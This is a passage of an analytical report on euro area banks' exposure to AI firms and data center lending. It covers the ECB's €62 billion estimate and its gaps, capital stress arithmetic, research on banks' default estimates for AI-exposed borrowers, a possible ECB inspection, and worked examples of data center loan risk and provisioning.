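| J65.03 | No such category | Software | See below |

The last code looks like a misprint. Section J, which covers information and communication, ends at division 63, and division 65 covers insurance and pension funds. The ECB almost certainly meant J62.03, the management of clients' computer systems, which follows J62.01 and J62.02. The €62 billion is unaffected if the mistake is only in the footnote, but if the search also used the wrong code, the total leaves out companies that run other firms' computers.

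### Errors in both directions

An industry code describes a company's main business, not how it uses a loan. A loan to a publisher of accounting software therefore counts in full, even if the company used it to buy an office. Programming and consultancy are large industries that banks were lending to long before ChatGPT, so a substantial part of the €62 billion may have nothing to do with the AI boom. The ECB did not break down the total by industry code, so readers cannot exclude the software companies.

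The ECB acknowledged gaps in its coverage of data centers classed as property companies (code L68.20) and of indirect lending, including loans through special purpose vehicles. These gaps may include many of the loans that a supervisor would most want to see.

AnaCredit also lacks data on loans made through subsidiaries outside the euro area, which matters because much of the world's AI construction is in the United States. It records loans but not bonds, so the €62 billion excludes any hyperscaler bonds that banks bought.

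Including publishers of accounting software and omitting data centers are errors that partly offset each other in the total. Even if the total were correct, it could be a poor guide to what banks would lose in an AI slump, because a slump that hurt data centers might help some software companies.

For the same reason, repeating the count every quarter might not show how fast AI lending is growing unless the errors stayed roughly constant. If most new data centers borrow through special purpose vehicles, the lending that the count misses will grow fastest, and the published share could stay near 1.2% while banks' real exposure rose.

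### What a loss would cost

The ECB's two figures imply the size of banks' total commitments to companies:

€62 billion ÷ 0.012 ≈ €5.2 trillion

Because the ECB rounded both figures, the true total could be between about €4.9 trillion and €5.4 trillion. If the search missed as much AI lending as it found, AI lending would be €124 billion, or about 2.4% of the total. For comparison, 3.44% of significant banks' loans to companies were non-performing in the first quarter of 2026, according to the ECB's quarterly statistics (2026). A loan is non-performing when the borrower is more than 90 days late or seems unlikely to repay in full.

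A 10% loss on €62 billion would be €6.2 billion. Banks would lose that much if, for example, a fifth of the borrowers defaulted and the banks recovered half of what those borrowers owed. This assumes that borrowers had drawn all the credit promised to them.

A loss of €6.2 billion would be small next to banks' capital. The figures in the May 2026 stress exercise imply that euro area banks had about €2.5 trillion of equity, so the loss would be about 0.25% of it. At the 10.02% annual return on equity that the ECB reported for significant banks, euro area banks would earn that much in about nine days.

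Supervisors look mainly at a narrower measure, Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) capital, which consists mostly of shares and retained profits, after deductions. In the first quarter of 2026, significant banks' CET1 capital equaled 15.99% of their risk-weighted assets. That was 4.8 percentage points above the average requirement for 2026, which was 11.2% according to Retail Banker International's *ECB reduces capital requirements*.

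To test how much room that gives them, suppose banks had only €1 trillion of CET1 capital, a deliberately low figure. At a CET1 ratio of 15.99%, their risk-weighted assets would be about €6.25 trillion. The table shows the effect of a 10% loss under different assumptions about the errors in the ECB's count.

| Assumption | AI lending (€ billion) | Share of commitments | 10% loss (€ billion) | Fall in CET1 ratio (percentage points) |
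|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the counted lending is unrelated to AI, and nothing is missing | 31 | 0.6% | 3.1 | 0.05 |
| The count is correct | 62 | 1.2% | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| Half is unrelated, and €62 billion is missing | 93 | 1.8% | 9.3 | 0.15 |
| All of it is related, and €62 billion is missing | 124 | 2.4% | 12.4 | 0.20 |
| All of it is related, and €186 billion is missing | 248 | 4.8% | 24.8 | 0.40 |

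Even if the search missed three-quarters of the lending, as in the last row, losing the entire €248 billion would lower the average ratio by only about four points, to 12%. The ECB's conclusion that direct losses would not threaten the banking system as a whole therefore does not depend on an accurate count.

### Why the average may mislead

Each bank has to cover losses from its own capital, however, and the ECB did not publish how the €62 billion was divided among them. An even split among about 110 significant banks would be roughly €560 million each. Lending for large projects is rarely spread that evenly, because judging a data center takes specialist staff, and a bank that has hired them will want to do more than one deal.

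If a medium-sized bank had committed €20 billion to companies, including €3 billion to AI firms and data centers, it would hardly affect the average, because €3 billion is less than 5% of the ECB's €62 billion figure. But AI would account for 15% of the bank's corporate lending, more than 12 times the average share.

If this bank has €2.5 billion of CET1 capital and a ratio of 16%, about the same as the average bank, a 10% loss on its AI lending would cost it €300 million, or 12% of that capital. A 30% loss would cost €900 million and reduce the ratio to 10.2%, below the average requirement. The ECB's average would not show this risk in advance.

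A 30% loss is also more plausible at one bank than across the whole system, because a bank with €3 billion in this market might have only ten or fifteen large loans, several of them dependent on the same tenant. Average CET1 capital ratios also varied, from 13.67% in Spain to 23.44% in Lithuania, though each bank has its own requirement. To judge the danger, a supervisor would need to compare each bank's AI lending with its capital and know which tenants its largest loans depend on.

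### Who else in the euro area funds AI

Banks provide only part of Europe's money for AI. *Funding the AI revolution* (Zander, 2026), an ECB blog post of 6 October, covered how sectors of the euro area fund the technology. *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), an earlier post on the same blog, looked at the danger from share prices. It found American shares close to their most expensive level on record relative to companies' average profits over ten years, a measure that smooths out good and bad years.

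According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the August post estimated that euro area households had about €440 billion in American technology shares, at third-quarter 2025 market prices. They held most of it through investment funds, often without knowing how much of their money depended on a few companies. Insurers and pension funds also had significant holdings. Europe's own technology companies were smaller and less highly valued, which made a crash that began in Europe less likely.

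Households' €440 billion in technology shares is about seven times the ECB's estimate of bank lending to AI firms. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many technology companies do much besides AI, and shareholders lose money as soon as prices fall, whereas a lender loses only if the borrower cannot pay. A 30% fall in these shares would cost households about €130 billion, more than 20 times the €6.2 billion loss in the bank example. Most of that loss would not reach banks, but some might if people who felt poorer spent less and the shops and builders they usually paid fell behind on their loans.

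### Loans to companies that AI may help or harm

AI may change how much businesses outside the AI industry earn, such as translation agencies, call centers and law firms, and therefore whether they can repay their bank loans. *Headwind or tailwind?* (Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues, 2026) studies how banks judged such borrowers after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It is an ECB working paper, so its conclusions are not an official ECB position.

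The analysis uses the one-year probability of default (PD) that each bank reports to AnaCredit for each borrower. Banks have reason to estimate PDs carefully because they rely on them in lending and provisioning. At banks that calculate capital requirements with their own models, a lower PD also reduces the capital required for the same loan.

The economists studied non-financial companies in Germany, France, Italy and Spain that were not listed on a stock exchange. The data, from 2021 through 2024, contained about 6.8 million observations, each recording one bank's view of one company in one quarter. They matched these records to company accounts, so they also knew each borrower's size and costs.

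To identify which borrowers AI was likely to affect, they used several existing indices of how far AI could do the tasks in each industry's jobs, along with one based on industries' actual AI skills, innovation and use. To estimate when banks would have noticed, they measured public attention to AI in each country and quarter, using Google searches and visits to Wikipedia pages about AI. Attention was flat until the third quarter of 2022 and then rose sharply.

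The economists found that banks changed their estimates most for borrowers in industries exposed to AI, and most when and where attention to AI was high, as expected if they were taking AI into account. On average, banks treated AI as good news. When attention rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation, the estimated probability of default (PD) of borrowers in the most exposed quarter of industries fell by about 5% relative to other borrowers.

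This 5% change is relative, so a PD of 2.0% would become 1.9%. On a €10 million loan of which the bank expects to lose 40% in a default, the expected loss would fall from €80,000 to €76,000. The effect is small for one borrower, but it appeared across five measures of exposure. It also appeared among companies that stayed with the same bank, so it was not caused by exposed companies moving to more generous lenders.

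Banks were less optimistic about companies that relied heavily on labor. These companies' PDs fell by only about 3%, compared with about 7% for companies that used less labor than the median. Buchetti and colleagues suggested that AI mainly reduces costs when labor is just one of several inputs. When a company sells people's work, as a translation agency does, AI may save on wages but may also let customers do without the company.

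### Specialist banks were the most optimistic

Many companies borrow from several banks, so the economists could compare different banks' assessments of the same company in the same quarter. They called a bank a specialist if at least 10% of its lending to companies before ChatGPT's release was in the borrower's industry. For each standard deviation increase in attention, specialists cut the estimated probabilities of default (PDs) of highly exposed borrowers by 11–16% more than other banks lending to the same companies. Specialists also ranked these borrowers as safer relative to their other borrowers, which suggests that they had not simply become more optimistic about everyone.

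Banks that had known a company for years judged it much as newer lenders did, so knowing the industry seems to have mattered more than a long relationship with the borrower.

Specialists may have seen opportunities that other banks missed, or they may have persuaded themselves that an industry they had already lent heavily to was becoming safer. The data could not show which explanation was correct, because the disagreement between specialists and other banks did not predict which of them was right.

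This makes concentrated lending more worrying for supervisors, because the bank with the most to lose from trouble in an industry is also likely to assign its borrowers the lowest probabilities of default, and so set aside less money for each loan. The study did not test whether the same holds for data center lending, but joint supervisory teams could check by comparing how several banks rate the same developer.

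### A smaller advantage for market leaders

Within exposed industries, banks raised the PDs of larger companies relative to those of smaller ones. The economists defined a market as one narrow industry in one country and ranked its companies by their sales in the three years before ChatGPT's release. They then compared companies that borrowed from the same bank in the same market and quarter. When attention rose by one standard deviation, the market leader's PD rose by about 8% relative to the smallest company's. For companies in the top tenth of their market, the figure was about 10%.

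Banks' better view of the industry also lowered the leaders' PDs, but by less than their competitors'. Banks therefore did not think that AI had made the leaders riskier than before. Suppose a leader's PD fell from 1.0% to 0.97% and its smallest competitor's fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. Both would look safer, but the leader's PD would have risen from 33% of its competitor's to 36%, an increase of about 8%.

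A plausible reason is that AI makes some of a leader's advantages cheaper to copy. A large accounting firm may have spent years building software and training staff to process thousands of tax returns, and a small rival can now rent an AI model that does part of the work. AI could also have strengthened leaders, since they have more data, customers and money to spend on it, but banks seem to have given more weight to the threat.

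Lending changed in the same direction. For each standard deviation increase in attention, a leader had about 3.8% less drawn credit and 2.4% less committed credit than if it had kept pace with its smallest competitor. The chance that one of its banking relationships would end in a given quarter rose by 1.2 percentage points from a base of 7.1%, and the chance that it would gain a new lender fell by 0.6 points from a base of 2.2%. In less exposed markets, larger companies showed the opposite pattern on both measures.

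The economists also checked whether borrowers later paid on time. Larger companies are normally less likely to fall into arrears or pay more than 90 days late. In highly exposed markets, that advantage shrank by 0.5–0.7 percentage points over the following year, compared with a base rate of 8.2% for such problems. It shrank even among companies to which banks had assigned the same average probability of default, so banks had, if anything, reacted too little to the larger companies' weaker position.

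### What the study can and cannot prove

Comparing several banks' views of one company is the strongest part of the design. Higher energy prices or a lost customer affect the company whichever bank is judging it, so they cannot easily explain why two banks disagree. Comparing companies within one market is also fairly strong, because it removes the effects of anything that happened to the whole industry.

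The 5% result is more open to other explanations, because it compares different industries. In 2022 and 2023, while attention to AI was rising, energy prices were high and the ECB was raising interest rates. These pressures may have hurt factories more than offices, where AI can do more of the tasks. Some of the difference that the study links to AI could therefore come from energy prices. Attention to AI varied between countries as well as over time, which helps to separate the two effects, but probably not completely.

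Buchetti and colleagues acknowledged three limits to their findings. They showed that banks changed their estimates, not that AI had made borrowers safer, and too little time had passed to check the average improvement against actual defaults. The later payment problems matched banks' view of market leaders, but banks might have been responding to early signs of trouble rather than predicting it. Less credit could also have made it harder for some leaders to pay on time.

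The study also measured an industry's exposure to AI, not whether a particular company used it, and the two can differ greatly. In an ECB survey of over 5,000 euro area firms, more than 70% reported using AI in the last quarter of 2025, but only 7% used it intensively. Two accounting firms have the same exposure in the study even if AI prepares most of one firm's tax returns and the other uses it only to write emails.

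Finally, the economists did not separate how much banks were willing to lend from how much firms wanted to borrow. A market leader may have had less credit because its bank became cautious or because the firm had enough cash.

The data also end in 2024, more than a year before the software selloff of February 2026. Banks may have become less optimistic about exposed industries since then. Extending the study through 2026 would show whether they revised their estimates along with the market.

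### What American banks said

By then, American banks had begun to distinguish more openly between borrowers. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, asked senior loan officers about AI in its January 2026 survey. According to GlobeSt's *AI Exposure Emerges as Factor in Bank Lending Decisions* (2026), a majority of banks were less likely to approve loans to companies that AI was harming. A moderate net share (banks that answered yes minus those that answered no) were more likely to lend to companies that benefited from AI. Standards hardly changed for companies with little exposure to AI.

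The survey asked about companies that banks had already identified as winners or losers, but identifying them is difficult. If a bank refuses to lend to a healthy company because it expects AI to ruin the business, the refusal may itself push the company toward default. The euro area study suggests that banks disagree about the same borrower often enough for such mistakes to be common.

### How large this exposure could be

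Banks have far more at stake in ordinary companies than in AI firms. If the most exposed quarter of industries accounts for a quarter of corporate commitments, which is only a guess, companies in those industries owe or could draw about €1.3 trillion, around 20 times the €62 billion.

Assume that borrowers had drawn all of it, that their average PD was 2% and that banks would lose 40% of a defaulted loan. The expected loss would be:

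0.02 × 0.40 × €1.3 trillion = €10.4 billion a year

A 5% reduction in the probability of default (PD) would lower the expected annual loss by about €0.5 billion. If banks had misjudged AI and the PD rose to 3%, the expected loss would increase by €5.2 billion a year, almost as much as the one-time loss of €6.2 billion on AI lending. Banks could absorb that too, and they would have years to adjust their interest rates and lending. But the losses would come from thousands of ordinary loans that a search for AI companies would not have identified beforehand.

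There was little sign of such losses by early 2026. The share of company loans that were non-performing had fallen slightly over the year, from 3.49% to 3.44%. The share whose risk had risen significantly since the bank made them also fell slightly in the first quarter, from 13.32% to 13.23%. These averages could hide increases in a few industries, and a company that is losing customers to AI may keep repaying its loans for years.

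Loans to households carry a similar risk. Hurlin and Pérignon's *The Safe-Tail Paradox* found that the people banks' scoring models rate safest are also those whose wages are most exposed to AI. The models reward high income and stable employment, and many jobs that offer both consist of work that AI may learn to do. A programmer with a large mortgage may therefore have an excellent credit score based on data from a period when programmers were rarely out of work.

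Banks hold relatively little capital against such borrowers because their probabilities of default (PDs) are low. If AI raised a programmer's PD from 0.5% to 1.5%, the expected loss on the mortgage would triple, although it would still be small if the house was worth more than the debt. The greater danger is that many such borrowers would lose income at once, perhaps in the same cities, and house prices there would fall when several had to sell.

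## November 2026: a possible inspection of data center loans

The ECB estimates that banks have committed roughly €62 billion to AI firms, but this figure does not measure how well they judged the loans. On 6 November 2026, news outlets reported that the ECB might examine that question. Unnamed people said senior officials had raised the idea of a review of data center loans, inside the ECB and with banks it supervises. The review might include on-site inspections of how banks forecast a data center's cash flow, value the collateral and decide how much to set aside for possible defaults.

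The idea was under discussion, and the ECB had not decided to go ahead. It does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

### Where the story came from

The earliest account, 界面's *欧洲央行考虑审查银行对数据中心的贷款，以评估人工智能相关风险* (2026), is a single paragraph from the Chinese news site Jiemian. It appeared at 23:36 Chinese time on 6 November (16:36 in Frankfurt) and cited only "reports". Eastmoney's *欧洲央行据称拟审查银行数据中心贷款 AI信贷风险持续发酵* (2026), a longer account by the news agency Cailianshe, followed within two hours and cited unnamed "media". Two accounts from 8 November, EconoTimes' *ECB Considers Review of Banks’ Data Center Lending Risks* (2026) and il Giornale's *Bce, faro sui prestiti. AI Ing ne vende 500 milioni* (2026), gave no source.

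None of the four reports identifies the organization that broke the story. Bloomberg is an obvious candidate because it broke the February story. The four reports agree so closely that they probably all derive from one original, so together they are hardly stronger evidence than a single story based on anonymous sources.

The story came out a day after technology shares fell sharply. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost $2.3 trillion in value on 5 November, according to Eastmoney, after Democrats won both houses of the US Congress and investors began to expect tighter limits on data center construction. The fall probably did not prompt the idea of an inspection, since officials had already discussed it among themselves and with banks.

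### What the ECB said in public that day

Also on 6 November, the ECB published a letter from its president to two members of the European Parliament. Lagarde (2026) wrote that the ECB was closely monitoring how companies finance AI construction, but did not mention a review. The omission is weak evidence against the story, because much of the letter was about whether technology companies' bond sales were raising EU governments' borrowing costs. Lagarde saw no significant effect so far.

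The letter helps explain why supervisors might want to test banks' forecasts. Lagarde warned that AI firms' debts could become harder to sustain if revenues fell short, for instance because a cheaper open-source model forced prices down or because energy, chips or grid connections were scarce. The firms have also committed to lease or buy AI infrastructure in the future, and these commitments do not appear as debt on their balance sheets.

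However, Lagarde also wrote that euro area institutions still had little exposure to AI-related debt, and that a shock would reach the area mainly through falling share prices and wider market turmoil. If that is right, the case for an inspection depends on large loans at a few banks or on the expectation that lending will grow.

### The dispute over leveraged loans

One of the unnamed people said that a data center review would be narrower than the ECB's review of leveraged finance several years earlier, which had strained its relations with banks. Leveraged finance is lending to heavily indebted companies, many of them owned by private equity firms that bought them with borrowed money. The accounts do not specify which review the person meant, but Eastmoney traced the dispute to the ECB's 2017 guidance, which it spent years pressing banks to follow.

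Under the guidance, a loan counted as leveraged if the borrower's total debt was more than four times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, or if a private equity firm or similar investor owned the borrower. The ECB wanted loans to borrowers with debt above six times earnings to remain exceptional, and expected banks to justify them.

Banks were also supposed to limit this lending, test what would happen if they could not sell the loans to investors, and check that borrowers could repay a substantial part of their debt within five to seven years.

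Banks objected that the definition was too broad because it covered companies with modest debts if a private equity firm owned them. They also thought a fixed multiple of earnings was unfair to businesses with steady income, which can safely carry more debt. They feared losing business to investment funds and American banks that did not have to follow the guidance.

The ECB kept the main thresholds. Lending above six times earnings needed an explanation but was not banned. The guidance was not legally binding, which made it easier for banks to accept but also to depart from. By 2021, loans above the threshold had become common. In March 2022 the ECB wrote to banks again with more detailed expectations about their limits and controls, and it later raised some banks' capital requirements because of their leveraged lending.

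A bank that finances the construction of a data center relies on other investors to take over the debt, and it could be stuck with the loan if they don't. Seven banks, including BNP Paribas and Société Générale, had a similar problem in 2022 after agreeing to provide about $13 billion for Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Investors' demand for such debt collapsed, and the banks held most of it for more than two years.

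### Why the same rule would not work for data centers

The 2017 guidance would not cover a typical data center loan, because it excluded project finance and commercial property lending. The exclusion made sense because buildings with long leases often support debts of more than six times their yearly income, and a lender can be fairly confident of repayment if the tenant is strong. The banks' argument about steady income therefore applies better to a data center leased to Microsoft for 15 years than to most of the companies they were defending in 2017.

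Lease income is steady only if the tenant keeps paying, and a ratio of debt to earnings does not measure that risk. This may be why the reported plan concerns cash flow, collateral and provisions instead of a debt limit. Inspectors would have to read individual loan files, which takes longer but leaves less room for disputes over definitions.

An inspection can also lead to action sooner than guidance did. Nearly five years passed between the guidance and the ECB's letter of March 2022. An inspection produces findings about a particular bank, and supervisors can turn the serious ones into binding demands.

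### How an inspection would proceed

Insurance Journal reported that in February the ECB asked a few banks for details of their lending. Inspectors would go further by selecting individual loans and recalculating the bank's figures. They would probably begin with the largest loans and those that depend on the same tenant, then compare the loan files with what the bank's managers told its board.

Patrick Montagner of the ECB's Supervisory Board explained its current approach to inspections in the blog post *On-site inspections* (2026). Inspections had become more focused, and their length had fallen to 203 days, according to Radiocor's *Banche*. Inspectors explain their preliminary findings and evidence while they are still at the bank, and again at an exit meeting. The bank hears the main conclusions before that meeting and before it receives the draft report, so it can correct factual errors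 and explain where it disagrees. In return, Montagner expects banks to promptly provide information and access to systems and staff.

An inspection that started in early January 2027 and took 203 days would end in late July, by which time supervisors have normally discussed draft SREP results with banks. The inspection might therefore have little effect on capital requirements until the following year, unless supervisors acted on the preliminary findings.

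The ECB has also given its supervisors an AI tool that retrieves comparable findings and measures from other banks. Data center loans are fairly new, so there may be few findings about them. Findings about commercial property loans, which raise similar questions about tenants and valuations, would probably be the most useful.

### Can the rent pay the debt?

A hypothetical loan shows how the three tests fit together. A bank lends €700 million at 6% against a finished data center, to be repaid in equal yearly payments over 15 years. A single tenant pays the rent and the running costs, leaving the borrower a net income of €100 million a year. The lease expires soon after the bank makes the loan, so the borrower still owes almost the whole debt when the tenant decides whether to renew. For simplicity, the example assumes the borrower still owes the full €700 million.

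The yearly payment is:

€700 million × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻¹⁵) ≈ €72 million

The first test is how many times the income covers this payment:

€100 million ÷ €72 million ≈ 1.39

Income could therefore fall by 28% and still cover the payment. If the tenant renews at a rent 30% lower, income falls to €70 million and cover to 0.97, leaving the borrower about €2 million a year short.

The borrower may still avoid default, because its owner may well pay €2 million a year to keep a valuable building. The bank could also spread the debt over 20 years, which would reduce the yearly payment to €61 million and raise cover to 1.15. But inspectors would ask why the bank had agreed to this. If the borrower was in financial difficulty, supervisors would treat the extension as a concession known as forbearance, which normally counts as a sign of higher risk. The bank would also be relying on the building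 to earn rent for another five years.

Losing the tenant would be much worse than a lower rent. If the building stood empty for a year, the borrower would have no income and would still owe €72 million in payments. A cash reserve equal to six months of payments, or €36 million, would run out halfway through the year.

### What is the building worth?

The second test is whether the bank could recover its money by selling the building. A common way to value property is to divide its yearly net income by the return that buyers want, known as the yield:

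€100 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ €1,429 million

At this value, the loan is 49% of what the building is worth, which looks safe. Now suppose that the rent falls by 30% and that buyers, who have become more nervous about AI, want a yield of 9%:

€70 million ÷ 0.09 ≈ €778 million

The building has lost 46% of its value, and the loan now equals 90% of what remains. A bank that has to sell quickly will probably get less than the full value. If it gets 25% less, it recovers about €583 million and is about €117 million short.

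| | Rent unchanged, 7% yield | Rent 30% lower, 9% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | €100 million | €70 million |
| Income ÷ yearly payment | 1.39 | 0.97 |
| Value of the building | €1,429 million | €778 million |
| Loan as a share of value | 49% | 90% |
| Price in a forced sale | €1,071 million | €583 million |
| Bank's shortfall | None | €117 million |

The bank loses money only if both assumptions fail. With the lower rent but a 7% yield, the building is worth €1,000 million and would bring €750 million in a quick sale, which still covers the loan. With the full rent but a 9% yield, a quick sale would bring €833 million. A bank that tested one assumption at a time would therefore find no loss, even though a slump in AI would probably make both fail at once.

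### How much should the bank set aside?

The third test concerns the provision. Suppose the bank estimates a 10% chance that the borrower defaults at some point during the loan. With a shortfall of €117 million, and before allowing for repayments, the expected loss is:

10% × €117 million ≈ €12 million

A 10% chance of default over 15 years is about 0.7% a year if spread evenly. If the bank only has to provide for the next 12 months, it sets aside about €0.8 million. If it has to provide for the whole life of the loan, the provision would be about 14 times larger, even if the bank's view of the borrower had not changed.

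The €12 million also depends on when the default happens. After four years the borrower would owe €568 million, less than the forced-sale price, so a default after that would cost the bank only legal fees and missed interest. If the 10% default risk were spread evenly over 15 years, the expected loss would be only about €2 million. The €12 million figure is more realistic if most of the risk comes at an early lease renewal. Inspectors would therefore need to check how many defaults the bank assumes in its model and when it assumes they happen.

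Banks also have to consider several possible futures, and they should calculate the loss in each one before taking the average. Suppose the bank thinks the two columns in the table are equally likely if the borrower defaults. It would lose €117 million in the bad case and nothing in the good one, so the average loss is about €58 million. Using the average forced-sale price of €827 million would suggest no loss, because the high price in the good case would offset the shortfall in the bad one. In practice it can't, since the bank never recovers more than it is owed.

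Even a correct provision covers only the average loss. If the bank made ten such loans to borrowers that all depended on one tenant, its provisions would total about €117 million. But if that tenant failed and all ten borrowers defaulted, the bank would lose almost €1.2 billion. Its capital would have to absorb the losses beyond the provisions, so inspectors would want to know which loans share a tenant.

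### When provisions must cover the whole loan

IFRS 9, the international accounting standard for loans and other financial instruments, requires that once a loan's risk has risen significantly, the bank must provide for expected losses over its whole life. Healthy loans are in stage 1, loans whose risk has risen are in stage 2, and loans that are in default or otherwise impaired are in stage 3. Stage 3 provisions also cover the loan's whole life, but the bank records interest only on the part it still expects to recover.

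Whether a loan moves from the first stage to the second depends on how much its risk has risen, not on how high the risk is. If a borrower's yearly probability of default (PD) rises from 0.7% to 2.1%, the loan will probably move, because many banks treat a tripling as significant. A loan whose PD rises from 3% to 4% may stay in the first stage, even though its borrower is more likely to default than the first borrower.

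IFRS 9 presumes that the risk has risen significantly once a payment is more than 30 days late, unless the bank can show otherwise. But it also requires the bank to use information about the future that it can obtain without undue cost or effort. A data center borrower may pay on time until the lease ends, so the bank should not wait for a missed payment if the tenant has already announced that it will leave or is running out of money.

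A fall in the building's value has a less direct effect. The standard is based on the chance of default, so a larger loss after a default is not by itself a reason to move the loan. However, a lower value can give the owner less reason to keep paying. In the example, the owner's stake shrinks from €729 million to €78 million, and the owner may decide to hand the building to the bank rather than work to keep it.

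The bank can also move a group of loans together if it has good evidence that their risk has risen but cannot yet tell which borrowers will suffer most. It might do this after a slump in AI, if the failure of one large tenant made it doubt others. Where its models lack data on past downturns, the bank can add a provision based on judgment, known as an overlay. Inspectors would look for a reasoned calculation behind the overlay, because a bank can also use an arbitrary overlay to smooth its reported profits.

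### The assumptions an inspector would challenge

The calculations are simple, so a bank and an inspector are more likely to disagree about the inputs than about the arithmetic.

A bank may assume that a tenant will renew its lease because moving thousands of machines is expensive. This is reasonable for a cloud company whose customers need uninterrupted service, but less so for a tenant that uses the site to train AI models, since it can do its next training run elsewhere. An inspector would compare the current rent with what new tenants are paying nearby, and check whether the lease gives the tenant a right to renew at a fixed price. Such a right protects the tenant from rising rents, but the bank is still exposed if rents fall because the tenant can leave.

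**Tenant credit.** The bank should know which company signed the lease, because a parent company does not have to pay a subsidiary's rent unless it has guaranteed it. If the tenant is a young AI firm, the inspector would ask how long its cash would last if it could not raise more, and how much of its income comes from its own investors. Lagarde's example of a cheaper open-source model is a useful test because such a model could hurt several AI tenants at once, even if people used AI more than ever.

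A late grid connection may be the greatest danger for an unfinished site. If the €700 million were fully drawn, a six-month delay would add €21 million in interest and cost the borrower €50 million in income. An inspector would ask for the contract with the grid operator, since the developer's timetable may be optimistic. A connected site gains when power is scarce, so a bank should not apply the same power scenario to connected and unfinished sites.

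**Refinancing.** The example is favourable to the bank because the borrower gradually repays the debt. *On-site insights* (Darrieux, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), published in the ECB's supervision newsletter, explains that many property loans are bullet loans, on which the borrower pays only interest until the whole amount falls due. On a €700 million bullet loan at 6%, the interest is €42 million a year. Even after a 30% cut in rent, income covers the interest 1.67 times, so the loan looks safer on the first test. But the borrower still owes €700 million at the end. If the building is then worth €778 million and a new lender will provide only 60% of that, or €467 million, the borrower has to find the other €233 million.

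A new loan may also cost more. In the week of the reported ECB discussions, Alphabet sold bonds due in 2045 at 1.85 percentage points above a benchmark rate, clearly more than it had paid in May, according to Eastmoney. Meta's premium on similar bonds was about 1.4 times Alphabet's. A special purpose vehicle with one building and one tenant would probably pay more than either. If the borrower in the example had to pay 8% instead of 6% on a new 15-year loan of €700 million, its yearly payment would rise to about €82 million. Even the full €100 million of income would cover that only 1.22 times.

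The building's value of €778 million assumes that someone will pay €70 million a year to use it as a data center. A site designed for AI training may be far from the cities where ordinary cloud customers want computing capacity, and its cooling system may suit only certain chips. If a buyer had to spend €150 million on changes and deducted it from the forced-sale price, the bank's shortfall would grow from €117 million to €267 million. An inspector would ask whether an independent valuer had considered these limits and the cost of changes, and whether the valuation included chips that belong to the tenant.

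The bank's answers also need to be consistent with one another. A loan officer may argue that the tenant will never leave because the site is built around its machines, while the valuer assumes that many other companies would want the building. Both could be partly right, but the more specialized the site is, the harder it is to replace the tenant.

### What would make the loan safer

A longer lease would make the most difference. If the lease had ten years left and the tenant paid throughout, the borrower would owe about €304 million when the lease ended. The forced-sale price of €583 million would be almost twice that debt, even after the same fall in rents and values. With a lease of the full 15 years, the bank would not need the tenant to renew, but it would still need the tenant to keep paying, so such a lease is worth much more with a profitable hyperscaler than with a start-up.

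A smaller loan also protects the bank. The forced-sale price is 41% of the building's original value, so a bank that had lent 41% instead of 49% would have lost nothing. On a €500 million loan, the yearly payment would be about €51 million, and the lower rent would still be 1.36 times that amount.

The bank can also write protections into the contract. It might require the borrower to keep spare cash in a reserve, instead of paying it to the owner, once cover falls below 1.2. In the example, this would happen when income fell below about €86 million, well before the borrower ran short. But if the rent drops from €100 million to €70 million in one step when the lease is renewed, the reserve will be empty just when the borrower needs it. The bank would do better to start building the reserve a year or two before the lease ends.

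A full guarantee from a strong company can replace much of this. Several tenants with leases ending in different years would also spread the risk, unless they were all AI start-ups that relied on the same investors. A bank can also sell part of the loan, as some were trying to do that autumn, but it has to find a buyer who accepts its assumptions about the rent and the building.

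## Autumn 2026: banks sell data center loans and other authorities ask questions

On 6 November 2026, the day the ECB's possible inspections became public, news outlets reported that the Dutch bank ING was trying to sell about a dozen data center loans worth roughly $500 million. The ECB supervises ING directly. Selling a loan moves the risk to the buyer, but some buyers borrow from banks, so part of the risk may stay in the banking system.

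### ING's auction

ING invited bids of at least $10 million each, due by 19 November, according to Cailianshe's *中期选举后“黑天鹅”真要飞？* (2026). Such auctions are uncommon, and this was one of the first to consist entirely of data center debt. The loans included debt linked to the operators Vantage Data Centers and CyrusOne, and a $25 million share of the financing for a very large site in New Mexico. The site is part of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build AI data centers.

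International Business Times' *ING Is Reportedly Selling $500 Million In Data Center Loans* (2026) also named ING as the seller, but the headline of Ehsan (2026), *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*, did not. These accounts probably all come from one report that cited unnamed people. On 18 November, Sing Tao Daily's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026) reported that ING and the French bank Société Générale together wanted to sell up to $800 million of data center debt, some of it for projects connected with Oracle.

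Sing Tao Daily linked the sales to fears of tighter regulation after the US midterm elections. Cailianshe reported that the newly elected governor of Texas, where many developers have sites, had called for an immediate halt to construction. But the auction became public only three days after the elections, and a bank usually needs longer than that to decide to sell a dozen loans. Banks that arrange large construction loans also routinely sell parts of them to make room for new lending, so the sale alone does not show that ING expected defaults.

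The price would be more informative. Suppose an investor offers 92 cents on the dollar for a loan that pays 6% a year and is due in three years. If the borrower repays in full, the investor earns about 9.2% a year. Selling all $500 million at that price would cost ING $40 million, less any provisions it had already made. Investors could bid low without expecting many defaults, because they would also want compensation for owning loans that are hard to resell and might suspect ING of selling its weakest ones.

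Other banks would not normally have to write down their own loans to match the auction price. A bank that intends to hold a loan until the borrower repays it can generally record it at the amount owed, less provisions. But a supervisor could use that price to question a bank that had not changed its provisions for similar loans.

### Oracle's notice in New Mexico

Oracle had sent the New Mexico site's developer a force majeure notice, according to Cailianshe and Ehsan. A force majeure clause excuses a company from its contractual duties while an event outside its control prevents it from fulfilling them. Eastmoney took the notice to mean that Oracle might not meet its obligations as planned.

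Such a notice does not by itself cancel a contract, and a developer can dispute whether the event qualifies. But if the clause lets a tenant start paying rent later, interest builds up on the loan while the building earns nothing, even though the tenant is large and solvent. A bank that checked only the tenant's credit could miss this risk.

### Four ways to shed the risk

Banks around the world were using outright sales, synthetic risk transfers, credit insurance and derivatives to reduce their data center risk, Eastmoney reported.

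Selling a loan outright is the most complete way for a bank to remove its risk. The bank gets cash and no longer depends on the borrower to repay, but it gives up the interest and may lose the customer. If the buyer is a private credit fund that borrows from the same bank, the bank still has a smaller, indirect exposure to the loan.

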